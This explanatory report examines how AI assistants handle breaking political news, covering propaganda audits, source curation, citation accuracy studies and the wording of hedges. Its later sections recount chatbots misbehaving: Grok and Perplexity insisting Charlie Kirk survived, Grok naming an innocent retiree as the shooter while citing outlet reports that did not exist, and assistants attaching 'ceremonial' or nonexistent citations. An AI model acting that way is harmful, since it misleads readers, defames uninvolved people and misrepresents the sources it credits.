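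| Test | What the questions covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sadeghi and Blachez | 15 false stories spread by Pravda | 33% of answers repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts, from famous falsehoods to obscure ones | 5% supported the claim |
| Maristany de las Casas | Five topics on the war in Ukraine | 18% cited a Russian state-attributed source |
| Nilsson-Julien | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 16.6% endorsed the material or treated it as legitimate |

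These percentages measure different things. The ISD figure, for example, counts any citation, even one that correctly presents Russia's position. Together they suggest that ordinary questions about Ukraine seldom produce propaganda, but that questions about an obscure claim, phrased in a propagandist's own terms, do so fairly often. After a breaking event, many people ask the second kind of question because they have just seen the claim and repeat its wording.

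Much of the argument about grooming concerns training data, but false pages about an hour-old story can affect the answer only through search. In the longer run, state control of the press may shape models even if no one plans it. Huo describes a study in Nature in which models gave more positive answers about China's government when asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found the same pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

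### Blocking, rating and curating

Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest remedy, but it does not always stop chatbots from finding the same false stories elsewhere. The Decoder reports that after Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025, it began citing the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK. Sadeghi writes that in NewsGuard's May 2025 audit, some chatbots no longer cited Pravda but still repeated its stories, citing other propaganda sites. In the ISD test, ChatGPT cited an RT article that an Azerbaijani website had reposted.

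ISD recommends that companies either blacklist Russian state-attributed sources or label them clearly. For political news, labelling seems better for official channels and openly state-controlled outlets, since users sometimes need to know what a government claims. Blocking makes more sense for covert fronts such as the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which falsely claims to be a human rights group. Users don't need it to learn Russia's official position.

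A rating system gives each outlet a score, which an assistant can use to rank results or decide how much support a claim needs. Ratings work best as a starting point, because they don't show whether a trusted newspaper is reporting its own findings or repeating a ministry's press release. They also don't exist for an eyewitness's new account, which may be the only first-hand source in the first hour.

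An approved list goes further by limiting the assistant to certain sources. In the Icelandic study, Einarsson and colleagues tested an extreme version before the August 2026 referendum. They had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once by searching the open web and once from about 670 articles on EU affairs that experts had written between 2011 and 2013.

| | Open web search | Curated archive |
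| --- | --- | --- |
| Answered the question | 91.5% | 48.5% |
| Factually accurate, when it answered the question | 85% | 89% |
| At least one source flagged by a reviewer | 35% | 6% |

The last row overstates the archive's advantage, because reviewers could flag its articles only for being out of date, while they could flag web pages as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The difference in accuracy in the second row could be due to chance. The clearest result is the difference in coverage. When the archive lacked the material, the model usually said so, which is better than guessing but not much use to someone asking about this week's debate. The archive stops in 2013, so it can't cover breaking news. A list of approved outlets that publish every hour would do better, but it would still miss reports from a local radio station that got to the scene first.

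Web answers with a flagged source were about as likely as the others to address the question, and reviewers saw no significant difference in how well the answers read. A user therefore can't judge an answer's sources from the quality of its prose.

Telling a model which sources to prefer had little effect. When Einarsson and colleagues added a list of trusted domains to the instructions, the share of citations going to those domains rose from 12% to 21% on the same questions. A company that wants to exclude a source has to filter the search results before they reach the model.

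*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest figures in favour of curation. In the study, 15 models assigned one of PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", to more than 6,000 claims that the site had already checked. Their scores are in macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives each verdict equal weight. Supplying summaries of PolitiFact articles raised the scores by 233% on average. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, and the summaries added another 0.16. Gemini models did worse with search than without it and rarely cited a source.

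DeVerna and colleagues came close to giving the models the answers. Each summary included PolitiFact's verdict, the database covered the claims in the test, and the right summary was among the top six results 98% of the time. The study shows that models can use a good fact check when they have one, but during a breaking event there usually isn't one yet. The researchers say they did not test breaking news and that performance on new claims may be worse.

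Licensed news is a compromise between an approved list and the open web. A deal with a publisher can give an assistant the full text of articles it couldn't otherwise read, and the assistant can still use other sources. But a national newspaper in a large market is likely to get an offer, while the best regional paper in the minister's country may not.

Open search with checks on each important claim is probably the most promising arrangement for breaking political news. The assistant would start with outlets that have good records, but would not automatically reject other pages. If a claim appeared only on partisan or unknown sites, the assistant would look for the original source, consider whether that source could have known it, and search for confirmation from a source with different interests. Einarsson and colleagues suggest having a second model vet each cited page against explicit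 criteria. That would add cost and delay to every answer, and nobody has shown that it works in the first hour of an event.

### Who decides which sources count

All of these remedies, except blocking a few obvious frauds, require someone to judge outlets that millions of people trust. In the United States, that judgement has become a partisan issue. In November 2024, Brendan Carr, then a Republican member of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to the heads of several large technology companies and accused NewsGuard of being part of a "censorship cartel". NewsGuard replies that it applies the same apolitical criteria to every site, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses its ownership.

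DeVerna and colleagues found that the GPT models with search mostly cited outlets with high NewsGuard scores, and that those outlets leaned left. The pattern remained when they excluded PolitiFact and when they used a different set of quality ratings, so it does not depend on NewsGuard alone. But "left" here means that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to share links to the site on Twitter, so it reflects an outlet's audience more than its articles. The study can't show whether left-leaning outlets are more accurate on average, the raters share a bias, or the search systems favour such outlets for some other reason.

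A fairer test would compare outlets with similar records of error and correction but opposite politics. If the conservative outlets consistently scored lower, the complaint of bias would be justified. If they scored the same, a left-leaning list of top outlets would not by itself show that the ratings were unfair.

NewsGuard also has a commercial interest in the problem, because it sells AI companies FAILSafe, a product that supplies data on false claims and the websites that spread them. Sadeghi, one of its editors, recommends FAILSafe in the same article that describes the problem. NewsGuard's findings may still be right, but this conflict is a reason to give more weight to independent tests and to ask for the full questions and scoring.

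Academic reviewers can have preferences too. Einarsson and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers, students with backgrounds in European affairs, might seem pro-EU. One of the sources the reviewers flagged most often was a broadcaster with a declared anti-EU stance. The researchers told the reviewers to judge sources by editorial standards, not political position, but only six answers had flags from two reviewers working independently, too few to reliably check whether different people would have made the same decisions.

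Definitions can also favour one view. FDD (2026), a study by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, uses the term "state-aligned" for media that repeat a government's agenda and lack editorial independence. It recommends that AI companies give less prominence to state-controlled media, and names outlets from Qatar, Russia, Turkey and China. Editorial control varies among such outlets, and Qatar's Al Jazeera maintains that it is independent. A company that adopts someone else's list should at least publish the definition and the reasons for each entry, and allow outlets to appeal. In the EU, governments have already made part of the decision by sanctioning outlets such as RT, though ISD says the European Commission still needs to clarify how sanctions apply to chatbot answers.

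Letting users choose sources gives less power to a company or a rating firm, but it has its own risks. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports 3,000 trials in which six models answered questions about the US midterms from fixed search results. Hagar varied only a short "memory" of the user's preferences. If the memory named a favourite publisher, that publisher was 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to be among the first three sources cited. If it said that the user distrusted mainstream media, citations shifted to the political right, and citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories rose by 6.3 points. Unlike a user who deliberately chooses sources, someone whose assistant remembers an offhand complaint about the media may not know what has been left out.

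Publishers also influence the selection by deciding whether AI systems can read their pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, cite research showing that reputable news sites block AI crawlers more often than sites containing misinformation do. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) describes a similar problem with state media, which are free to read, while quality newspapers usually have paywalls or block crawlers. Publishers have good reasons to block crawlers, since an assistant that summarises their work may reduce their readership and revenue. But each newspaper that does so makes data voids a little more likely, and other material can take its place. In their own audit, Allaham and Diakopoulos used detection software to estimate that about 16% of the sources cited by four AI search tools were AI-generated.

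Even a widely trusted outlet can be missing from the answers for technical reasons, without anyone having decided to exclude it. Across the 287 web answers in the Icelandic study, the system never cited RÚV, the country's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. When the researchers asked the same questions in the experiment with the trusted-domain list, RÚV received 50 citations with the list and 50 without it. The model and search tool were the same, but the runs took place a few days apart and the second required citations in a fixed format.

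## Whether citations support the claims

An assistant has to show readers which source each claim came from. The cited page has to exist and support the sentence that cites it, and if the claim is open to dispute, the sentence has to name whoever made it.

Suppose that an hour after an explosion at a regional assembly, someone asks an assistant what happened. It replies, "A missile from the neighbouring country hit the regional assembly this morning and killed 40 people," and links to a post by the governor. The post does say this, but the answer presents one government's accusation against another as established fact, and the death toll later proves to be 17. Adding "according to the governor" would have fixed the sentence.

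The sentence itself needs to name the governor as the source, because most readers don't open the link. Settled facts don't need a named source, and adding one can wrongly suggest that they are disputed, as in "According to the BBC, Leo XIV is the pope."

### The EBU and BBC study

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, produced *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. It is one of the largest tests of how assistants handle news. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, working in 14 languages, put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audience searches, such as "What did Marine Le Pen do?"

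The organisers hid the assistants' names from the 271 journalists who graded the answers. The journalists checked each answer's accuracy, sourcing and context, whether it separated opinion from fact, and whether it added opinions of its own. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

Of the 2,709 answers to the shared questions, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue of any size. Serious sourcing problems appeared in 31% of the answers, serious accuracy problems in 20%, and a serious lack of context in 14%. The accuracy figure includes misquotations, which the table leaves out.

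| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Factual accuracy | Context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with serious sourcing problems from 31% to 18%, and the share with significant issues of any kind from 45% to about 34%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of serious factual errors. Accurate answers don't always come with good citations. In the BBC test, Claude got 90% right without once linking to the BBC.

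Gemini's sourcing score was so poor partly because 42% of its answers had no link to a specific page. In 54% of them, it credited a broadcaster with a phrase like "according to Radio France" but gave no link, or linked to someone else. The test may have encouraged this. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and the EBU suspects that Gemini complied only by naming the broadcaster. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster might see this less often.

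### What the journalists found behind the links

Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT all linked to nonexistent pages on the website of the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. NRK worried that on polarising subjects readers would think it had quietly removed articles.

More often, the cited page existed but did not support the claim. ChatGPT gave the Swiss broadcaster SRF precise figures for China's exports, but many of those figures were in neither of the two sources it cited. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations" because they give an impression of research without backing up the claim.

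A page can contain every number in a sentence and still not support it. ChatGPT wrote that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. Both numbers were in the source, but researchers had enough information to investigate only 29 of the events, so the finding was 25 out of 29, a much higher proportion. A check that only looks for matching numbers would have missed this error.

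Some answers also presented opinions without saying whose they were. When Czech Radio asked what NATO does, Copilot stated as fact that membership provides "the best security guarantees in modern history", a claim from an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra. In an answer to Radio-Canada, Copilot repeated as fact the White House's account of how it had calculated US tariffs, although several economists had refuted it.

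An assistant can also attribute a claim to the wrong person or organisation. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, when SVT had only reported what critics said. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with an analysis linking climate change to the Los Angeles fires, but the claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Such errors matter more in political news than in coverage of fires, because a reader who thinks a broadcaster has taken sides may discount the rest of its reporting.

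### Has sourcing improved?

The BBC had earlier run its own smaller study of the same four assistants, using answers from December 2024. In the BBC's results alone, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. With samples of 362 and 237 answers, that drop is unlikely to be due to chance. Answers that seriously confused opinion with fact fell from 12% to 3%. Serious accuracy problems fell only from 31% to 25%, which could be chance, and Gemini's sourcing hardly changed.

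Two differences between the rounds complicate the comparison. The BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free versions in the second, so the assistants may have improved more than the figures suggest. But the second round was probably easier, because coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer of them concerned stories that were still developing.

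It also makes the study a weak guide to breaking news. The closest results to breaking news are worrying. When the assistants answered "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", 47% of the answers had a significant issue, not counting sourcing problems, even though the earthquake had happened about two months earlier. The figure was 9% for a question about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup.

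The broadcasters had an interest in the result, since they were judging how AI companies treated their own work, and CBC/Radio-Canada is among the media organisations suing OpenAI. Hiding the assistants' names prevents graders from favouring one product, but they could still be too harsh on all of them. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, and some of that gap is probably due to stricter grading. The study also had no human-written answers for comparison, and the companies have since replaced most of the models.

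When the EBU (2025) published the results, it said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. A second international round does not seem to have appeared. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the October 2025 figures in its report on an EBU appeal in Geneva.

### What a good answer looks like

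The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), published alongside the study, sets out four requirements for a good answer to a news question. The answer should give correct information, include the context a reader needs, separate opinion from fact, and be clear about where the information came from.

The toolkit is more specific about sources, which should cover every key claim, be relevant to the question, contain the particular information the assistant cites them for, and be reasonably easy to open. The answer should credit them correctly and disclose any partisan connection. Perplexity quoted a "commentator" on why President Zelensky doesn't wear suits without disclosing that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice president, JD Vance.

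At 3:05 p.m., a good answer about the interior minister might read: "One newspaper reported at 2:00 that she has handed in her resignation, citing two unnamed officials. Her spokesman denied this at 2:20. I have found no independent confirmation of the report." The first sentence would link to the newspaper's story and the second to the spokesman's statement. The third describes the assistant's own search, so it needs no link.

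The toolkit treats paywalled pages and pages in another language as sourcing failures because users can't easily check them. Applying this rule too strictly could do harm, since the newspaper that broke the story about the minister may have a paywall, and the best source on a foreign government is often in that country's language. It would be better to cite the original and add an accessible page that reports the same information, making clear that the second page is not separate evidence.

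### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

The EBU left Google's AI Overviews out of its study because Google often did not show them for current news questions. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), from Washington University in St. Louis, examined the overviews on a much larger scale, using 55,393 trending searches run from a US location between 13 March and 21 April 2026. Google showed an overview for 13.7% of all the searches and 7.5% of those about politics.

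Xu and colleagues split the overviews into 98,020 claims. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared each claim with the pages its overview cited. It found support for 89% of the claims and none for the other 11%. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. For example, one overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited said the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

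An overview contained about 13 claims on average, so even a modest error rate affects many overviews. About 58% of the overviews that the researchers could check had at least one unsupported claim. The share of unsupported claims was lower in politics than in most subjects, at about one in 16, though only 162 of the overviews were political.

The true rate may be lower than 11%. The researchers did not collect the text of social media posts and videos, which some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages, especially weather forecasts, had also changed before the researchers collected them. Breaking news has the same problem, because a live blog that supports a sentence at three o'clock may no longer contain the passage at six. An assistant could reduce the problem by stating when it read each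 page.

The test was lenient in other ways. A claim passed if any of the overview's cited pages supported it, and half the overviews cited eight or more pages. So a reader who opens only the link beside a sentence could find nothing relevant, even though the claim passed. The test also had no category for missing attribution. If an overview had cited the governor's post for the missile claim, the sentence would probably have counted as supported.

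Xu and colleagues found little relationship between the quality of an overview's sources and whether its claims matched those sources. A company that limits its assistant to reputable outlets therefore still has to check that the assistant's claims match what those outlets reported.

### Five links and one origin

Even when every link supports its sentence, the links together can make a claim look better established than it is. In circular sourcing, several pages seem to confirm one another but all lead back to the same report. For example, the assistant might answer the question about the minister with "Multiple outlets report that she has resigned," followed by five links that all rely on one outlet's story.

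| Page | Where it got the claim | Independent evidence that she resigned? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The newspaper | Two unnamed officials | Yes |
| A news agency | The newspaper | No |
| A broadcaster's website | The agency | No |
| A foreign news site | The broadcaster, in translation | No |
| An online encyclopedia | The foreign site and the agency | No |

All five links trace back to the newspaper's reporting. An accurate answer would say that one newspaper has reported the resignation and other outlets are repeating its story.

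To count origins, an assistant can find the sentence that makes the claim on each page and check whom it credits. It then follows the credits from page to page until it reaches a document, a named or unnamed person, or a reporter who saw the event. Pages that trace back to the same origin count as one. If two pages trace back to different people, the assistant still has to consider whether one could have heard the claim from the other. A page that gives no source shouldn't count as an additional origin, particularly if it appeared after the newspaper's story and has the same details or quotations.

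Origins are counted separately for each claim. If the agency also telephoned the minister's spokesman, its report is original evidence of the denial but still a copy for the resignation. If one of its reporters then reached a cabinet member who had seen the letter, the resignation would have two origins.

Suppose a report has a one in five chance of being wrong. If five newsrooms each reported the story independently, the chance of all five being wrong would be 0.2 to the fifth power, or about one in 3,000. If four of them copied the first, the chance would still be one in five, because copies add no evidence. Real newsrooms are never as independent as the first case assumes, because the same official can mislead several of them.

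Assistants' citations often obscure where information came from. The Belgian broadcaster RTBF found that Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" when citing articles that came almost entirely from news agencies and carried a shared byline. If another Belgian site had run the same agency story, an answer citing both would have appeared to have two sources. In another answer in the EBU's toolkit, Gemini supported a statement about Greenland by linking to an AI answer in a shared Gemini chat.

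Sometimes readers can't trace a claim to a source they can check. Asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a Wikipedia page for the claim that the gesture was part of his appeal to extremist communities. The page attributed this to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled Le Monde article. Neither the EBU nor Xu and colleagues counted the original sources behind each answer's links, so their results don't show how common circular sourcing is.

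### Links raise trust even when they are random

Many people treat a link as a sign of quality without opening it. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people answers from a commercial chatbot with zero, one or five citations. The citations were either relevant or random. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random.

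Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less. That result is harder to interpret, because people chose whether to check. Poor links may have lowered their trust, or people who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check. The experiment also wasn't about breaking news, where people might be more careful or in more of a hurry.

Few users would discover a bad link, because only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, according to *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026). Journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer properly could take several hours.

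People's trust in an AI answer also seems to depend on the news brands it cites. Reeves (2026) reports this in a second article, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, which covers a survey about publishers' role in AI answers. An assistant that cites a respected outlet for a claim the outlet never made is therefore using that outlet's reputation to make the claim more credible. The mistake may also reduce trust in the outlet, since 42% of UK adults in a BBC survey said they would trust the original source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

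Bigger, clearer links would help the minority of readers who use them, but everyone else needs the important information in the sentence itself. People who will never open the governor's post can still learn the source from "the governor said", and they learn more from "one newspaper reported" than from a row of five links.

Companies can also check citations before the user sees them. The model that Xu and colleagues used agreed with human judges on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, so automatic checking looks feasible, though it would add some cost and delay. If no page supports a sentence, the assistant should remove the sentence or search again rather than attach the nearest link. But a check for support alone would still approve the missile sentence, because the governor's post supports it. The checker also needs to confirm that the sentence names whoever made the claim.

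## How confident an answer should sound

An answer can link to the right page, name whoever made the claim and still sound more certain than the evidence allows. Readers use words like "confirmed", "reportedly" and "unclear" to judge how far they can rely on a sentence, and those words can overstate or understate the evidence.

### Calibration in 100 early claims

An assistant is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often its claims turn out to be true. Suppose it describes 100 claims as "confirmed" in the first hours of various events, and 80 turn out to be true. Most readers would expect nearly all confirmed claims to be true, so the assistant is overconfident. Calling each claim "probably" true would have been about right, while calling them all "doubtful" would have been underconfident.

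A single answer can't show whether an assistant is well calibrated. If the assistant calls a resignation probable and the minister stays, it may still have judged the evidence correctly. Measuring calibration requires collecting many claims that express confidence in the same words and checking later how many were true. An audit that only marks answers right or wrong doesn't do this.

A well-calibrated assistant should also show readers which claims are more doubtful. If it knows that four in five early claims turn out to be true, it could write "probably" beside each of 100 such claims and be perfectly calibrated, but readers wouldn't learn which ones to doubt. Suppose 60 of the claims rest on a document or a named official with direct knowledge, and 58 of those are true. The other 40 rest on unnamed sources, and 22 are true. The assistant would be far more useful if it stated the 60 plainly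 and marked the 40 as unconfirmed.

The 80% figure is invented, but it may not be far off. In the Twitter study by Zubiaga and colleagues, 70% of the rumours that were eventually settled were true.

### Hedges, disclaimers and vagueness

A hedge is wording that marks a claim as uncertain. The most useful hedges apply to one claim and include the reason for doubt, as in "Two unnamed officials say the minister has resigned, but her spokesman denies it."

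A general disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes", applies equally to everything the product writes, so it can't help a reader decide whether to believe a particular sentence. It may still help put readers on guard against persuasion. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people saw a general warning before a chatbot tried to change their views.

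A vague answer can look cautious without being useful. "There are reports of developments concerning the minister's position" is almost impossible to get wrong because it contains almost no information. The user doesn't know who reported what, or how good the evidence is.

### The killing of Charlie Kirk

A gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at Utah Valley University on 10 September 2025. When a user on X asked whether Kirk could have survived, Grok replied, "Yes, he survives this one easily." Another user objected that the shot had gone through Kirk's neck, and Grok called the footage a meme video with edited effects. According to Futurism, Grok later wrote that official statements had confirmed the death, but by the next morning it was describing Kirk as "alive and active as of today". CBS News found a dozen Grok posts from that day saying he was alive.

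The footage was authentic. NDTV's *From 'Still Alive' To 'Satirical'* (2025) reported that Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, analysed several of the videos and found no sign of tampering.

Perplexity's account on X also told a user that Kirk was still alive. In a post it later deleted, it called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario", much as Perplexity would dismiss reports of Maduro's capture four months later. A spokesperson told CBS News that the company "never claims to be 100% accurate". That general disclaimer would not have helped anyone who read the post. The company has since removed the bot from X.

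Both bots used cautious phrases, which make a false answer sound careful. NewsGuard's *After Kirk Assassination, AI ‘Fact Checks’ Spread False Claims* (2025) quotes Perplexity's denial, which began with "It appears". Grok ended one of its denials with a promise to update "if new info emerges", although the information had emerged the day before.

Grok also made the opposite mistake. After officials had confirmed the death, it told users that reports about it "remain conflicting". This was also a factual error, though it may seem safer than saying Kirk was alive. Reports conflict when sources in a position to know disagree, not when strangers who doubt a video contradict official statements. S. Shyam Sundar, who studies AI at Penn State University, told CBS News that if enough online material casts doubt on a death, a chatbot may pick up on some of it. An assistant that measures doubt by the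 number of posts will treat any event that attracts conspiracy theories as unsettled.

Too much doubt about true reports is an old problem for AI assistants. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalyses a 2024 experiment in which ChatGPT 3.5, a model long out of date, checked 40 political headlines, half of them true. The model identified 90% of the false headlines, but it was unsure about 65% of the true ones and called another 20% false.

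On 11 September, Kirk's death was an established fact and nobody had publicly identified his killer. A well-calibrated assistant would have stated the death without hedging and said that the police had not named a suspect. Grok instead repeatedly cast doubt on the death and named a killer.

### Naming the wrong man

CBS News found ten posts in which Grok misidentified the suspect before officials released his name. In one that NewsGuard quotes, Grok cited "verified reports from CNN, NYT, and Fox News" for the claim that the suspect was Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat from Utah. None of the three outlets had reported this. Mallinson, a retired banker then aged 77, lives in Toronto and was there at the time. He found out when his daughter called to say that his photograph was circulating online, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Canadian man falsely named as Charlie Kirk’s shooter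 on social media* (2025).

The rumour seems to have come from an X account impersonating a Fox affiliate in Reno. PolitiFact found that one post repeating it had more than 992,000 views. That post used the word "allegedly" and credited Fox News, but neither the hedge nor the attribution helped Mallinson. Grok eventually acknowledged its mistake, but by then other people were sharing the wrong name and face.

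The more harm a false claim would do, the more confident an assistant should be before making it. If it were 80% sure of a suspect's name in each of ten shootings and published all ten names, it would on average accuse two innocent people. Users would benefit little, since they would only learn the names slightly sooner. Utah's governor, for example, named the man in custody less than two days after Kirk was shot.

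An assistant should not name a private person as a suspect until police or prosecutors have done so and it has read their statement or a reliable report of it. Even then, it should describe exactly what they have announced. PolitiFact noted a year after the shooting that police had taken two people into custody that day and released both. Adding "allegedly" does not justify naming someone sooner, because readers remember the name.

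A user may already have a name for the suspect and ask whether it is right. The assistant can answer, "Police have not named a suspect, and I have found no reliable report that identifies this man." It shouldn't do what Grok did and add a home state, a political party or a description of a photograph. Such details make a false accusation more convincing and help people find the person accused.

Pictures can also imply too much confidence. Grok generated "enhanced" versions of photographs that the FBI had released, and a Utah sheriff's office reposted one before warning that it seemed to be AI-enhanced. The image distorted the clothing and facial features of the man in the photograph. This kind of enhancement guesses at detail the camera did not record, but the result still looks like evidence.

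### A caution in the sixth paragraph

Even a specific and accurate hedge can come too late. In its 2026 test of foreign propaganda, NPR asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers who had received medical treatment in France had stayed there illegally. Meta AI first attributed the claim to the French magazine Le Point, then set out "what's been reported". It did not say until the sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", that it "couldn't find official French government or Ukrainian government confirmation". It repeated the caution at the end.

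Le Point had never published the story. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated the magazine. NPR did not count the answer as debunking the story. Morgan Wack, the researcher at the University of Zurich, told Huo that such caveats are better than nothing, but he doubted their value "if you have to scroll through seven things repeating disinformation" to reach them.

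Moving the caution to the top would have helped, but it also warned about the wrong problem. It would have led readers to think that a respected magazine had broken a story governments had not yet confirmed, when the magazine had not reported it at all. A better opening would have been: "I found no evidence for this. A video with Le Point's branding makes the claim, but I can't find any such report from the magazine."

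The placement of a hedge matters even more when other software reuses the answer. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) describes an experiment with texts about artificial sweeteners that had passed from one AI model to another. Hedged language became more assertive along the way, and readers found the result more credible. They also rated its level of confidence as more appropriate than the original's (4.74 versus 3.72 on a seven-point scale). Readers are therefore unlikely to notice that a hedge is missing. A hedge in the same sentence as the claim is probably more likely to survive than one four paragraphs later, though the experiment did not test this.

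### How readers respond to stated uncertainty

A company might avoid hedges because it expects them to reduce users' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the live BBC News website with 1,531 (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In one text, people read that 1,484,000 people in Britain were unemployed. Some saw only that number. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, or a sentence saying that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

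Across the four online experiments, giving a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, while a verbal statement of uncertainty lowered it by 0.55, a moderate one. Trust in the people behind the number hardly changed when they gave a range (a drop of 0.03) but fell by 0.21 when they used words. On the BBC website, adding a range to the unemployment rate made readers see it as less certain but did not measurably reduce their trust. Adding only the word "estimated" made no noticeable difference to how certain people thought a number was.

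In one of the experiments, people who disliked immigration trusted migration figures less, but they reacted to the stated uncertainty in the same way as everyone else. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) found a similar pattern for Covid-19 statistics among 10,519 people. Stating the uncertainty slightly reduced trust in the number but not in its source.

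These results support giving a range when someone has calculated one, but early death tolls rarely come with one. After the explosion at the regional assembly, the hospital director counted 12 bodies and the governor claimed 40 dead. It is better to give both figures with their sources than to write "between 12 and 40 dead", which would look like a statistical estimate.

Whether hedges help people reach the right conclusion matters more than how they affect trust, since trust is only useful when the answer is right. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right exactly half the time. For some of them, half the AI's answers, chosen at random, began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but". This group got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those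 who saw the same answers without hedges. People who had no AI did about as well as the hedged group, at 74.2%.

Kim and colleagues also tested impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but". The table shows how often people answered correctly, depending on whether the AI was right and whether it hedged.

| Type of hedge | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
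| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm not sure, but" | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear, but" | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both types of hedge helped people resist wrong answers and made them doubt some right ones. The impersonal hedge cast more doubt on right answers, perhaps because people took it as a statement about the evidence. Those who saw it were more likely to think that the AI had found conflicting information or that the question was inherently hard. An assistant that has merely failed to find confirmation should therefore write "I found no confirmation", and use "it is unclear" only when the evidence itself is unclear. The breakdown is exploratory, so the exact figures are uncertain.

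Coloured highlighting seems less promising. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans text from Google's AI summaries on subjects such as gun control and inflation. In one version, green marked statements with support online, and orange marked those with conflicting or missing evidence. Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on a seven-point scale and willingness to share by 0.179. When only the orange appeared, trust was 0.338 points lower than with both colours.

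People who saw the highlighting also spent about five seconds less on each answer. In the medical experiment, by contrast, the share who said they had searched the internet themselves rose from 23% to 34% when the AI hedged in the first person. The tasks may explain the difference, since Kim's participants had to get an answer right and Li and Aral's only had to rate one. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) is another reason to be careful with visual markings. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more without helping them catch its errors, and a more structured display reduced how often they clicked links or searched.

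A hedge can also lead people to the wrong conclusion. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) asked 304 people to judge statements before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses with moderate confidence changed beliefs the most. When the AI expressed low confidence, people were more likely to move away from its position, often because they had misread it. Someone who reads a muddled sentence about an unconfirmed resignation may conclude that the minister has definitely stayed.

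None of these experiments involved breaking news. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they isolate one cue at a time, whereas people in real conversations meet many at once. Still, in all of them, the exact wording made a large difference, so a company should test its hedges on users before adopting them. Microsoft gives the same advice in its design guidance, where it suggests "I'm not sure, but it seems" as a model and warns that such measures can backfire.

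### When a hedge is worth adding

The basic reason to hedge early claims is that assistants often get them wrong. The Kirk posts and the audits of the past two years support this, though error rates vary widely between products and questions.

A company also has to assume that its assistant can tell which claims are weak. Kim and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident, so a model's confidence is a poor guide. For news, the assistant can instead check whether a claim rests on a document, a named witness or one anonymous report, and whether anyone involved denies it. This check will miss a well-sourced error, but it would have caught Grok's claim about Mallinson, because no report from the three named outlets existed.

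Readers must then notice the hedge and respond sensibly. On average, they did so when the answer opened with "I'm not sure, but". They mostly overlooked "estimated", and an answer that sounds very unsure can lead them to believe the opposite of what it says.

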